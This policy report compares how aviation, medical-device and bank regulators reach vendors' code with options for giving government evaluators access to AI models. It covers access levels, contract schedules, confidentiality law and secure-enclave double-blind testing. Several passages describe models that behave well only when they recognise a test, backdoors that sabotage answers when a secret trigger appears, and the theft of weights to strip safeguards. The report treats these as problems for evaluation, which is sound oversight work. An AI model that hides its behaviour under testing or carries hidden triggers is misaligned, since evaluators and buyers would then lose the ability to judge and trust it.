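- **Access agreements.** The material stays in the contractor's repository, and officials view, download, annotate or modify it there, either online or in person. The contract has to set out what they may do.
- **Escrow.** A third party keeps the material and releases it to the government if a specified event occurs. The contract might name the contractor's bankruptcy, for example.

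Access is suitable when delivery is too expensive or isn't feasible, as long as access meets the government's needs throughout the life of the programme. An access agreement resembles the FAA's visits to a software developer, except that the official's rights come from a clause that had to be included in the contract before signing.

An AI model can belong partly to each category. Suppose a developer adapts its general-purpose model to read maintenance logs, and the Pentagon pays for the work. The Pentagon might acquire broad rights in the logs, the new tests and perhaps the changes it paid for. But the original model is a commercial product that the developer built with its own money, and the changes won't run without it. So even if the Pentagon owns the adaptation, it may have no right to examine the original model, which determines most of the system's behaviour.

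Government buyers are under some pressure to find out more about the models they adopt. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency can hardly confirm that a system is controllable without evidence from its developer, but the instruction to make advanced models widely available makes it harder to reject a developer that provides too little.

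Bargaining over terms can escalate, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

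The dispute was about how the military could use the models, and the public accounts don't suggest that Anthropic had refused to let anyone inspect them. But the case still bears on access in two ways. A military buyer that dislikes a developer's terms can evidently go beyond buying elsewhere and apply a label that may deter others from using the developer too. The majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By that reasoning, a defence ministry has grounds to want a fixed copy of a model on its own computers, which is the form of access developers are least willing to grant.

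The extent of the Pentagon's leverage is unsettled. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

### Bills that would require access

Congress could replace these bargains with a legal duty. The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers of the most advanced models to take part. On request, they would have to provide material that could include the underlying code, training data, weights, and details of the architecture and training. A developer that didn't comply couldn't deploy its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway.

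Under this bill, the department could demand every layer of an AI model and keep a copy, which is more than the FDA asks of pacemaker manufacturers. But developers would only have to take part in testing. The department couldn't block a model just because it did badly in the tests, whereas the FAA and FDA can refuse approval.

Other proposals are less specific about what officials would see. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which outlines frameworks for transparency, assessment and security testing. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

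## Which access arrangements could be used for AI models

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, US government evaluators will have to keep negotiating for access. They could still borrow methods from the FAA, the FDA and bank supervisors, but some of those methods depend on legal powers that AI evaluators lack, and others depend on engineers being able to read the software.

| | FAA | FDA | Bank supervisors | US testing of AI models |
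|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Certification statutes and 14 CFR Part 21 | Device law, with non-binding guidance on documents | Examination statutes and the Bank Service Company Act | Voluntary agreements and Executive Order 14409 |
| Submitted | Plan, configuration index and accomplishment summary | Ten documents, without code | Little, except for certain capital models | Whatever the developer agrees to |
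| Available on request | Source code, tests, problem reports and other supporting data | Anything further that the decision requires | The bank's model list, validation reports and vendor contracts | Not public |
| Who does the review | Designees widely, FAA engineers by sample | FDA staff | The bank's validators, then examiners | CAISI, the NSA and staff from other agencies |
| How officials reach vendors | Through the applicant's contract, or directly if the vendor applies | Master files, if the vendor consents | Through the bank, or by examining some service providers | No published arrangement |
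| What refusal costs the firm | Its certificate, and sometimes a fine | Its clearance or approval | Orders or fines for the bank, lost customers for the vendor | No statutory penalty, but possibly government sales |

The last column is sparse partly because little information is public. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director didn't name the companies taking part in the voluntary testing programme.

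### Unreadable weights, frequent changes and no licence

An FAA reviewer can trace a requirement, such as that a fuel light must reject stale readings, to a line of code. Nobody can trace a rule such as "don't help anyone make a nerve agent" to particular weights in a model. Training slightly adjusts billions of weights, and those that make a model refuse a dangerous request may also help it translate French. Researchers can sometimes link a pattern of internal activity to an idea such as honesty, but this falls far short of a complete trace. Models also do many things for which nobody wrote a requirement.

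Checking the version is easier, because a checksum works on a file of weights as well as on a flight-control program. An evaluator can use one to confirm that the developer released the same weights the evaluator tested. But a model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), the tools it can use, and the surrounding program that turns it into an agent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this surrounding program can significantly affect performance even when the model stays the same. The model may also change a good deal in the weeks between testing and release. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the exact version of every part, similar to the FAA's configuration index.

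A voluntary tester also can't withhold a licence. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for serious consideration of approval regulation, in which a developer would need government permission to release an advanced model, and lists steps governments should take first. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) are more doubtful that the FDA's approach would fit. The product being approved is hard to define when many firms adapt the same model, and nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. An insulin pump has one purpose, and its maker can test whether it delivers the right dose. A general-purpose model has no comparable test, so a licensing agency would still have to decide what evidence to ask for.

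### How much an evaluator can learn from queries

Banks can check a model that predicts defaults without seeing its code, by comparing its predictions with a year of actual defaults. The same method works for an AI model's routine errors if someone records what happened. It does not work for rare and disastrous behaviour, because the evaluator would have to wait for the disaster to happen.

Evaluators therefore try to provoke such behaviour in advance. Under the sampling rule from the FAA's reviews, they need about 3/p representative queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction p of cases. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs, they need about three million queries. A model that answers 100 million queries a day would show that behaviour about 100 times a day.

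Three million short questions are affordable, at $30,000 if each costs one cent. An evaluator with a week of access would need to send about five a second, so the developer might have to lift its usual rate limits. But if each query is a long task that costs $10, the total is $30 million, or three times CAISI's annual budget. The queries also have to be representative, which is difficult because nobody knows what customers will ask next year and attackers will choose inputs that ordinary customers never send.

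More queries also don't help if the model behaves differently under test. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of test queries as tests and always behaves well on those. The evaluator then needs about

3 / (p(1 − r))

queries. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, three million becomes 30 million. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough, and the evaluator can't tell this from a clean result. The problem isn't hypothetical. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research raised it about the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

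Models may also have seen the questions before. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with CAISSI (the new abbreviation for CAISI) to develop 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and withheld them from developers. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally about 50% accurate; the best reached roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous.

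Results from the 600-question test are useful evidence about common behaviour. But even if a model had passed every question, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 0.5%, and only for similar questions.

### The argument over API and deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs, as with an ordinary API account. Charnock and colleagues report the paper's argument that queries can't efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that particular inputs set off).

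Suppose someone has trained a model to sabotage its answers whenever the input contains a secret eight-letter code. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, such codes, so an evaluator who tried three million at random would have about one chance in 70,000 of finding the right one. A defence ministry has more reason than most buyers to worry about such sabotage.

With grey-box access, an evaluator can see some of the model's internal activity and the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). Suppose a planning model, given a certain order, has a one-in-a-million chance of starting its reply with the word "fire". With black-box access, the evaluator would need about three million replies to the same order to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An evaluator who can see the probability of every possible next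 word could read that chance from a single query. The evaluator still has to think of the order, and many harmful replies begin with harmless words.

White-box access adds full access to the model's internal activity and to the gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output. Evaluators can use this access to search for inputs that cause bad behaviour instead of guessing, or to alter the internal activity and see what the model does. Charnock and colleagues say such methods can uncover behaviour that querying misses. But finding nothing would not prove that a model had no backdoor.

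*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system, works whatever the model's internal design, and carries less risk than stronger forms. AI systems are also easy to query repeatedly. The paper doesn't settle when an auditor needs more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest. But it overstates the case by treating black-box results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The two match only if the model doesn't recognise the test and the developer has supplied the version customers will use.

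Deeper access creates risks and extra work for developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator could work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it outputs, and might even recover some of its weights with white-box access. An evaluator who works with several developers could unintentionally pass one company's know-how to another. Developers would also have to assign staff to supervise the work.

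The same paper suggests that these problems are manageable, because an API can provide some grey-box and white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators can do the rest on site. This seems right for the developer's security, but a ministry can't type classified questions into a system that the developer can read. The paper also argues that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks for companies, since they already volunteer for outside assessments. That inference is weak, because most of those assessments involved limited access for a few days, and a company that accepts them may still decide that white-box access has more drawbacks than benefits.

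*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's internal test results. It reports that this access is highly limited and depends on the developer's discretion. The 737 MAX shows why such access matters, since the evidence of the test pilot's slow reaction was in Boeing's records, not in MCAS itself.

### Access in proportion to risk

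The FAA and FDA both set their requirements according to the worst harm a failure could cause. They can do this because each product has a stated purpose, and engineers can work out what would happen if it failed. The FDA also lists some uses that require Enhanced Documentation, such as testing donated blood for infections, so there is less to argue about.

A developer of a general-purpose model can't predict how customers will use it, so evaluators have to scale access by what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to the standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

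| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The scheme is somewhat circular because an evaluator may need AL2 access to discover that a model warrants it. A sensible rule would set the starting level from facts known before testing, such as the amount of training and the developer's own results, and let evaluators move to a higher level if they find something worrying. Evaluators should also assess the model with its safeguards off.

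A buyer can more easily decide how much access to require because it knows what it wants the product for. A ministry could require little access for an assistant that summarises public news, and much more for one that helps plan operations. It would need to revisit that decision whenever officers found a new use for the product.

Evaluators should also get more time when the risk is higher. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities in one to three weeks. Executive Order 14409 sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 working days. The full period would meet the EU standard, but developers can offer less.

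### A short file and a right to see the rest

The FAA receives three documents about an aircraft's software and can request everything else. This arrangement works because the FAA can use those documents to identify what else to request, and an applicant that refuses a request risks its certificate. The arrangement failed with MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, because FAA engineers didn't know what to ask for.

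The file submitted for an AI model should therefore be short but list what other material exists. It could describe the model's intended behaviour, the dangerous topics in its training data, its safeguards and the kinds of incident the developer tracks. Its most valuable part would be an inventory of every internal evaluation, including those the developer abandoned or didn't publish. An official who sees that a developer ran six tests for deception and reported four can ask about the other two. The developer should also have a duty to report later changes, like the one Congress imposed on makers of large airliners in 2020.

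If a developer won't share its results, evaluators can ask for a signed statement about them. OpenAI once attested to METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. Such a statement takes the developer very little effort, but the evaluator has to trust it, so an agreement should let the evaluator check some of these statements against the developer's records.

On-site review like the FAA's is the obvious way to check an AI developer's safety claims against its evidence, although evaluators can't trace requirements into a model's weights. Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with chemical weapons. A reviewer could look up the questions behind that figure, read a sample of the answers, check how staff graded them, and confirm that the tested safeguards match those in use. If staff had graded 5% of the answers wrongly, a random sample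 of 60 would probably include at least one error.

The FAA's timetable would need to change for AI models, because a developer may release a new model during the four weeks' notice that the agency used to give. Evaluators who work at the company all year, as examiners do at the largest banks, would avoid this problem.

### Who does the review

An FAA designee's findings matter because the FAA authorises the designee and an aircraft maker needs the findings to get its certificate. The METR team at Anthropic also works inside the firm under review, but its findings don't count towards any approval. To copy the designee system, a government would first have to give the findings legal or contractual effect. As a buyer, it could refuse to accept a product until an approved assessor had signed off on it. The government should also choose or approve the assessor itself, since Boeing's designees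 show what can happen when reviewers fear their employer.

*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein et al., 2024) divides an audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it, and different bodies can do each part. As summarised in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Stein and colleagues propose that private auditors do high-volume work that involves little risk or sensitive information, such as running standard benchmarks, while public auditors with security clearances handle critical risks.

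CAISI's work with Scale partly follows this pattern. The government chose chemistry, and Scale helped build the test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could easily build more such tests, which would be good business for the company.

The government's side of this division is currently weak in the United States. According to ABC News, the government hired a new CAISI director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. A small centre with such unstable leadership would struggle to judge critical risks across several developers, even with good access.

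The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the nonprofit MITRE, to check the government's assessments. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. The centres are less independent of the Pentagon, which already has contracts with them and would designate them under the proposal. Those ties matter little if the question is whether a model can hack, but they matter more if the Pentagon is eager to buy it.

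The White House accord of 29 September is less clear about the choice of reviewer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. Banks similarly validate their own models before an examiner arrives, but the accord has no examiner. It is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

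### Files sent straight to the government

Many AI products combine one company's application with another company's model. The application's seller may know little about how the developer trained the model, and the developer may not want to tell a customer that could become a rival. The FDA's master files solve this problem for medical devices by letting a vendor send confidential information to the agency alone. The conditions that make master files work mostly hold for AI, since developers want the business and many buyers need the same information. One file could save a developer from answering the same questions repeatedly.

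A government would have to adapt the system to frequent model updates. Each file should refer to an exact version of the model and lapse when the developer retires that version. The agency that keeps the files would also need to tell buyers more than the FDA tells device makers, because a ministry buying a product has to decide how far its officers can rely on it. No law requires such files for AI models, so buyers would have to insist on them, and a large developer might refuse a small agency.

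### Updates under a plan

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), an FDA presentation of its guidance, explains the limits of the agency's change control plans. If an update misses the plan's performance criteria, or the company departs from the agreed test methods, the company must work out whether it needs a new filing. A plan applies only to the device version that the FDA authorised it with.

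Approval in advance works when the company can predict what a change will affect. Retraining a tumour detector on images from a new scanner may make it better or worse at finding tumours, but the detector won't learn to write malware. Retraining a general-purpose model could change its behaviour in areas that nobody planned to test. The FAA faces a milder version of this problem. Under its advisory circular on airborne software, a developer that modifies an approved program analyses the extent and impact of the change and decides what to verify again. Engineers can do this by following the connections in the code, but they can't trace the effects of a change through a model's weights in the same way.

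A plan for AI models would therefore need a broad set of tests after every update, including some the developer hasn't seen. Small corrections to the system prompt could go ahead if the model passed these tests. New tools, more freedom to act without a human, or a new underlying model should require a new review.

Each update should be compared with the version that the evaluator examined. If a plan instead let each update score one percentage point lower than the previous version, a model that started at 95% could fall to 85% after ten updates without any update having failed. The FDA guards against a similar problem in its 510(k) route by requiring a company to compare a new device with the earlier device as it was before any changes under a plan.

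The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) accepts that a bank may urgently need a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A military buyer could take the same approach with AI models, but it should set an end date for the exception so that urgency doesn't become a permanent reason not to test.

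### An access schedule for a planning assistant

A defence ministry wants software that plans supply convoys. The software uses orders, maps and vehicle records to propose routes, loads and fuel stops for an officer to approve. A contractor builds the product on a general-purpose model from an AI developer. The ministry will run it on a classified network with no connection to either company. The contract is worth $40 million.

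The ministry can't refuse anyone a licence, so it writes its access rights into a schedule to the contract. The developer signs the schedule along with the contractor, because the contractor's promise alone wouldn't bind the developer.

| Item | Provider | Mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, known limits and list of hazards | Contractor | Submitted | Officers and testers need it throughout |
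| System prompt, tools, permissions and settings | Contractor | Submitted | They change what the model does |
| Weights of one fixed version, with a checksum | Developer | Submitted | The network is disconnected |
| Inventory of all internal evaluations | Both | Submitted | The ministry learns what it can ask for |
| Summary of training data, including military and dual-use topics | Developer | Submitted, directly to the ministry | The contractor needn't see it |
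| Test results for each update | Both | Submitted | The ministry decides whether to install it |
| Full evaluation reports and transcripts | Developer | Available on request | They are long and may contain dangerous details |
| Error rates and thresholds of safety filters | Developer | Available on request | An attacker could use them |
| Problem reports from other customers, without names | Contractor | Available on request | They may reveal faults that testers missed |
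| Version without safeguards | Developer | Inspected | Testers need it briefly, on machines the developer can't monitor |
| Training data and the methods used to select it | Developer | Inspected | Reviewers can search it without taking a copy |
| Training code and records of training | Developer | Inspected | A copy would be valuable to rivals |
| Interviews with engineers | Both | Inspected | Staff may know of problems that no report mentions |

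The weights are the hardest item to obtain. A developer that refuses to submit them might agree to run the model at a cloud company cleared for classified work, but the ministry would then lose access to the assistant whenever the connection failed. The ministry could also choose a model with published weights. That would avoid a dispute over who holds the weights, but the ministry would still need the training records, which developers don't necessarily publish.

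A licence to run software may forbid taking it apart, so the contract has to let the ministry examine the inside of its copy. The ministry also needs people who can do this work, and could bring in a federally funded centre or its national equivalent.

Before accepting the assistant, the ministry tests it on 3,000 realistic planning tasks that neither company has seen. If it makes no serious errors, the ministry can be 95% confident that its serious error rate is below about 0.1%, provided the tasks are representative and the model behaves as it would in real use. At 50 plans a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean one serious error every 20 days on average, so an officer still needs to approve the plans. The ministry should also test how often officers catch planted errors.

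After acceptance, the ministry can check the assistant against outcomes, as a bank does with its models, by comparing hundreds of predictions with the convoys' actual fuel use and arrival times. A year of peacetime driving would reveal little about how the assistant plans under attack, just as a year of low unemployment reveals little about how a model of loan defaults performs in a recession.

The companies must answer each request within five working days and give written reasons for any refusal. The ministry holds back $10 million until the companies have delivered every submitted item, the first inspection is complete and the product has passed its tests. It pays the rest in stages and can stop using the product, or end the contract, if either company breaks the schedule. These terms give the companies a reason to cooperate but are much weaker than a regulator's power. A developer with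 billions of dollars in other revenue may give up its share of $40 million, and once officers depend on the assistant, the ministry may be reluctant to switch it off.

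## Which confidentiality protections could be used for AI models

A developer that agrees to an access schedule still faces the risk that its material will spread further. An agency might have to publish it, an official might leak it, or a hacker might steal it. A competitor might learn from it, for instance by hiring an evaluator who has seen it. Another part of the government might want it for a purpose the developer never agreed to, such as a prosecution or an intelligence operation. Existing safeguards protect against some of these risks much better than others.

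| Harm | FAA | FDA | Bank supervisors | Gap for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Exemption 4, and most records stay with the applicant | Exemption 4 and a rule against releasing trade secrets | Exemption 8 | Exemption 4 may not cover the government's own test results |
| Leaks by officials | Trade Secrets Act | The same Act, and a law on manufacturing secrets that covers "any person" | The same Act, and rules on supervisory information | The Act generally doesn't cover contractors' staff |
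| Theft | Source code stays with the software developer | Applicants don't normally submit code | Examiners can read highly sensitive files on site | Testing in private may require a copy of the weights |
| Use by competitors | Many reviewers already work for the software developer | Master files hide a vendor's design from its customer | Contracts between banks and vendors | One evaluator may work with several rival developers |
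| Use for another government purpose | Release generally needs consent, a court order or other legal authority | The law on manufacturing secrets limits sharing outside the health department | Agencies may share files with each other, though privilege survives against private parties | Executive Order 14409 calls for limits on use, but the government hasn't published them |

These laws mostly control what leaves the government, and do much less to limit what one agency may do with material that another collected in confidence. This matters for AI because the NSA, which decides which models the voluntary testing scheme covers, also gathers foreign intelligence, and a model that is good at hacking could be useful in that work. A dispute over reuse has already helped to defeat one US regulator's attempt to get access to source code.

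### Regulation AT

On 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash, the prices of stock index futures and many other US share-based products plunged and recovered very quickly. Two years later, a coding error cost Knight Capital, a securities trading firm, more than $460 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, proposed new rules for automated trading in December 2015. The proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), would have required trading firms to test their programs and monitor them during trading. It would also have required firms to keep every version of the source code they used, with a record of who made each material change, when and why.

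Firms would have kept their trading source code, but the CFTC proposed to treat it like ordinary business records under section 1.31 of its rules. Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department may inspect such records, and the firm must produce them promptly, according to the National Law Review's *CFTC Issues Sweeping Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Automated Trading*. Either agency could therefore have obtained a trading algorithm without a subpoena. Before the proposal, the CFTC needed a subpoena to get source code, and a firm can challenge a subpoena, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016).

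Many firms and trade groups objected, arguing that the code was valuable intellectual property, that hackers might steal it from government servers, and that officials should need a subpoena to get it. Some doubted that regulators would understand the code. Others said it wouldn't explain a bad trade without the log files that record what the program did. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, replied that regulators couldn't reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

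The CFTC's commissioners approved a revised proposal in November 2016 by two votes to one. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the agency said it had never wanted routine access to code, and it dropped section 1.31 from the proposal. Instead, staff would use a subpoena to investigate a possible violation, or a "special call", a demand from the agency's head of market oversight, to study an unusual market event. The commissioners would have to approve either one. Firms would keep their code for five years, along with any change records and log files they produced in the ordinary course of business. A new trading-volume threshold also reduced the number of firms covered to about 120. Some commenters had feared the rule would cover thousands.

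The CFTC argued that after a market disruption it needs to find out what happened, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. It also pointed out that registered firms already have to let it inspect their records, and that the Trade Secrets Act and the CFTC's own statute forbid staff to reveal trade secrets.

*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) accepted that the CFTC could examine source code but objected that the code's owners would have no say. A firm can contest a subpoena's scope, timing and manner, and can claim legal privilege. The proposed special call allowed neither and wouldn't have been faster, since both routes required a vote. The proposal also didn't stop market oversight staff from passing the code to the CFTC's enforcement division, which could then have read it without a subpoena.

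Giancarlo's other main objection, about data security, was that the secrecy laws the CFTC cited were already in force and hadn't prevented breaches elsewhere in government. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. A week before the vote, the OCC had disclosed that a departing employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could no longer find the drives. Giancarlo suggested that the rule require staff to read code only at the owner's premises or on offline computers, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC had mentioned on-site and offline reading as options, but only in its explanation of the rule, so the binding text didn't guarantee either.

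The proposal also covered code that trading firms had bought from vendors and never seen. A firm that couldn't produce such code could instead have the vendor certify that it was meeting the requirements, and check that the certification was accurate. Giancarlo called this infeasible. He also warned that other regulators and foreign governments would copy the rule, and noted that the US government had opposed China's attempts to see American companies' code.

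In June 2020 a new majority of CFTC commissioners voted three to two to withdraw both proposals. The agency also decided not to pursue any rule that would compel firms to hand over source code without a subpoena (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). Brian Quintenz, who voted for the withdrawal, called the earlier plan "likely unconstitutional", though no court had ruled on it. Rostin Behnam, who dissented, replied that the market's dislike of a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. The withdrawal also ended the proposed duty to preserve code and log files, even though a trade group for investment funds had supported keeping code and a record of changes.

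The CFTC had good reason to want an alternative to the subpoena, because a regulator should be able to investigate an accident without accusing anyone. But it could have let firms contest a special call and barred enforcement staff from using the code unless they obtained it separately. An agreement on AI testing could include both terms. Evaluators could tell prosecutors they had found evidence of a crime, and the prosecutors would then have to demand the evidence themselves. This would slow some cases, so the agreement would need an exception for imminent danger. Any promise about how officials store or return material should also be in the binding text.

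### Why a secrecy law can't protect weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on rented computers and train away its safeguards, whereas a competitor that obtains a design document still has to build the product. Trading code is also valuable to a thief, but a firm that discovers the theft can change its strategy. Releasing a new AI model does not stop a thief from using the stolen one.

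Criminal penalties can deter an official from leaking model weights, but they can't recover a leaked file. They also have little effect on a foreign intelligence officer beyond the reach of US courts. An agency that holds weights therefore has to prevent even one copy from getting out.

The size of a model's weights file gives it a little protection against copying. A model with 744 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 744 gigabytes. If its server could send out only 10 kilobytes a second, which is enough for more than 1,500 words of English, copying the weights over that connection would take more than two years. Anthropic has said it may add a limit of this kind to servers that hold readable weights. The limit wouldn't stop someone inside the building from copying the weights onto a drive, because 744 gigabytes fits on one the size of a matchbox.

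### Where the weights could stay during a test

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could see the tests | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | The developer | The developer, if it keeps logs | Whatever the developer's tools allow |
| Supervised room | The developer, or an evaluator who gets past the supervisors | The developer, unless its staff stay away from the machines | Almost any experiment, during the agreed hours |
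| Government-held copy | Anyone who breaks into the government's system | The government | Anything its staff and hardware can manage |
| Secure hardware | The developer, or anyone who breaks the hardware or hides a leak in the software | The evaluator, or anyone who does the same | Run programs that both sides have approved |

Leaving the weights on the developer's servers is cheapest and suits most routine tests. A supervised room would apply Giancarlo's suggestion to models. Evaluators would work there on a machine that holds the weights and has no network connection, and would leave with only the notes and results that the developer's security staff had checked. They could examine the model's internal activity and change their plans from hour to hour. However, anyone who checks the results will learn something about the tests.

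A government-held copy of the model gives evaluators the most freedom but creates the most lasting risk. It makes sense when a ministry will run the model on a disconnected network anyway. It is hard to justify for testing alone, because an agency that tested models from five developers would hold all five companies' most valuable files, and a single break-in could expose them all.

### How secure hardware works

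A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, as RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains. The company that owns the computer can't read what is inside. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. An outsider can check that signature to confirm which software will handle their data before sending any.

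Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use such an enclave to hide the weights from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer:

1. One side starts the enclave, and each side checks the signed fingerprint.
2. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the code that runs the test.
3. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
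4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side, or both, they chose beforehand.

The review is difficult because the code may contain trade secrets. The method therefore lets each side hide parts of its code if software confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list might include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the hidden code won't send the questions to the developer, even without knowing exactly what it calculates.

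Both sides still have to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together against them. The protection fails if the chip's secret leaks or someone finds a flaw in the hardware. It also makes it harder to follow up on a strange answer, because an evaluator who wants to try something the approved program can't do has to submit new code and wait for the developer to approve it.

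### Trials in 2025 and 2026

In an early trial in 2024, staff from Anthropic and the UK institute ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of test data, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports three standard tests of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 500 prompts each. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs large models, so the trial was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave handled fewer than two tokens a second, while the GPU handled 202. At the enclave's rates, the three million queries needed to catch a one-in-a-million behaviour, at 500 tokens each, would cost about $87,000 and take one machine 26 years.

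The trial also had to use a compressed model because memory was limited. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. An evaluator working this way would test a slightly worse model than the one customers use. The trial did show that an enclave can sign a result together with fingerprints of the model and the test, so that a customer can later check whether the model they are using is the one that was tested.

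Newer hardware has removed much of the slowdown from secure mode. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. Running the model on eight GPUs in secure mode slowed it by about 7% in ordinary use and by about a third when evaluators recorded its internal activity. The larger slowdown occurred mainly because the recording tool makes the main processor send the GPUs many more separate instructions, which secure mode encrypts. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for the company whose platform Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in good results. Even so, a one-third slowdown is well worth accepting for white-box methods that developers would otherwise rarely allow.

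In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights Google doesn't publish. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government evaluator, used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. Neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

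Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 article about the same type of chip. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Trask and colleagues don't publish Gemini's scores, so the trial is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

The protection was also incomplete. The evaluators couldn't inspect all the code because Google would have had to rewrite much of the model's software to use only open components, which the team considered too large a task. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report, so Google supplied the model, the cloud and part of the proof that it couldn't see the questions. That may be acceptable for a commercial safety test, but a defence ministry should want someone else to do the verification.

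The model was small enough to run on a single GPU. The largest models need many connected machines, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

### When the evaluator has the secrets

A ministry's test questions can reveal which weapons it worries about or which networks it expects to defend. Even unclassified questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of this in about half of 31 models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) suggests that double-blind tests could be particularly useful to government bodies for this reason.

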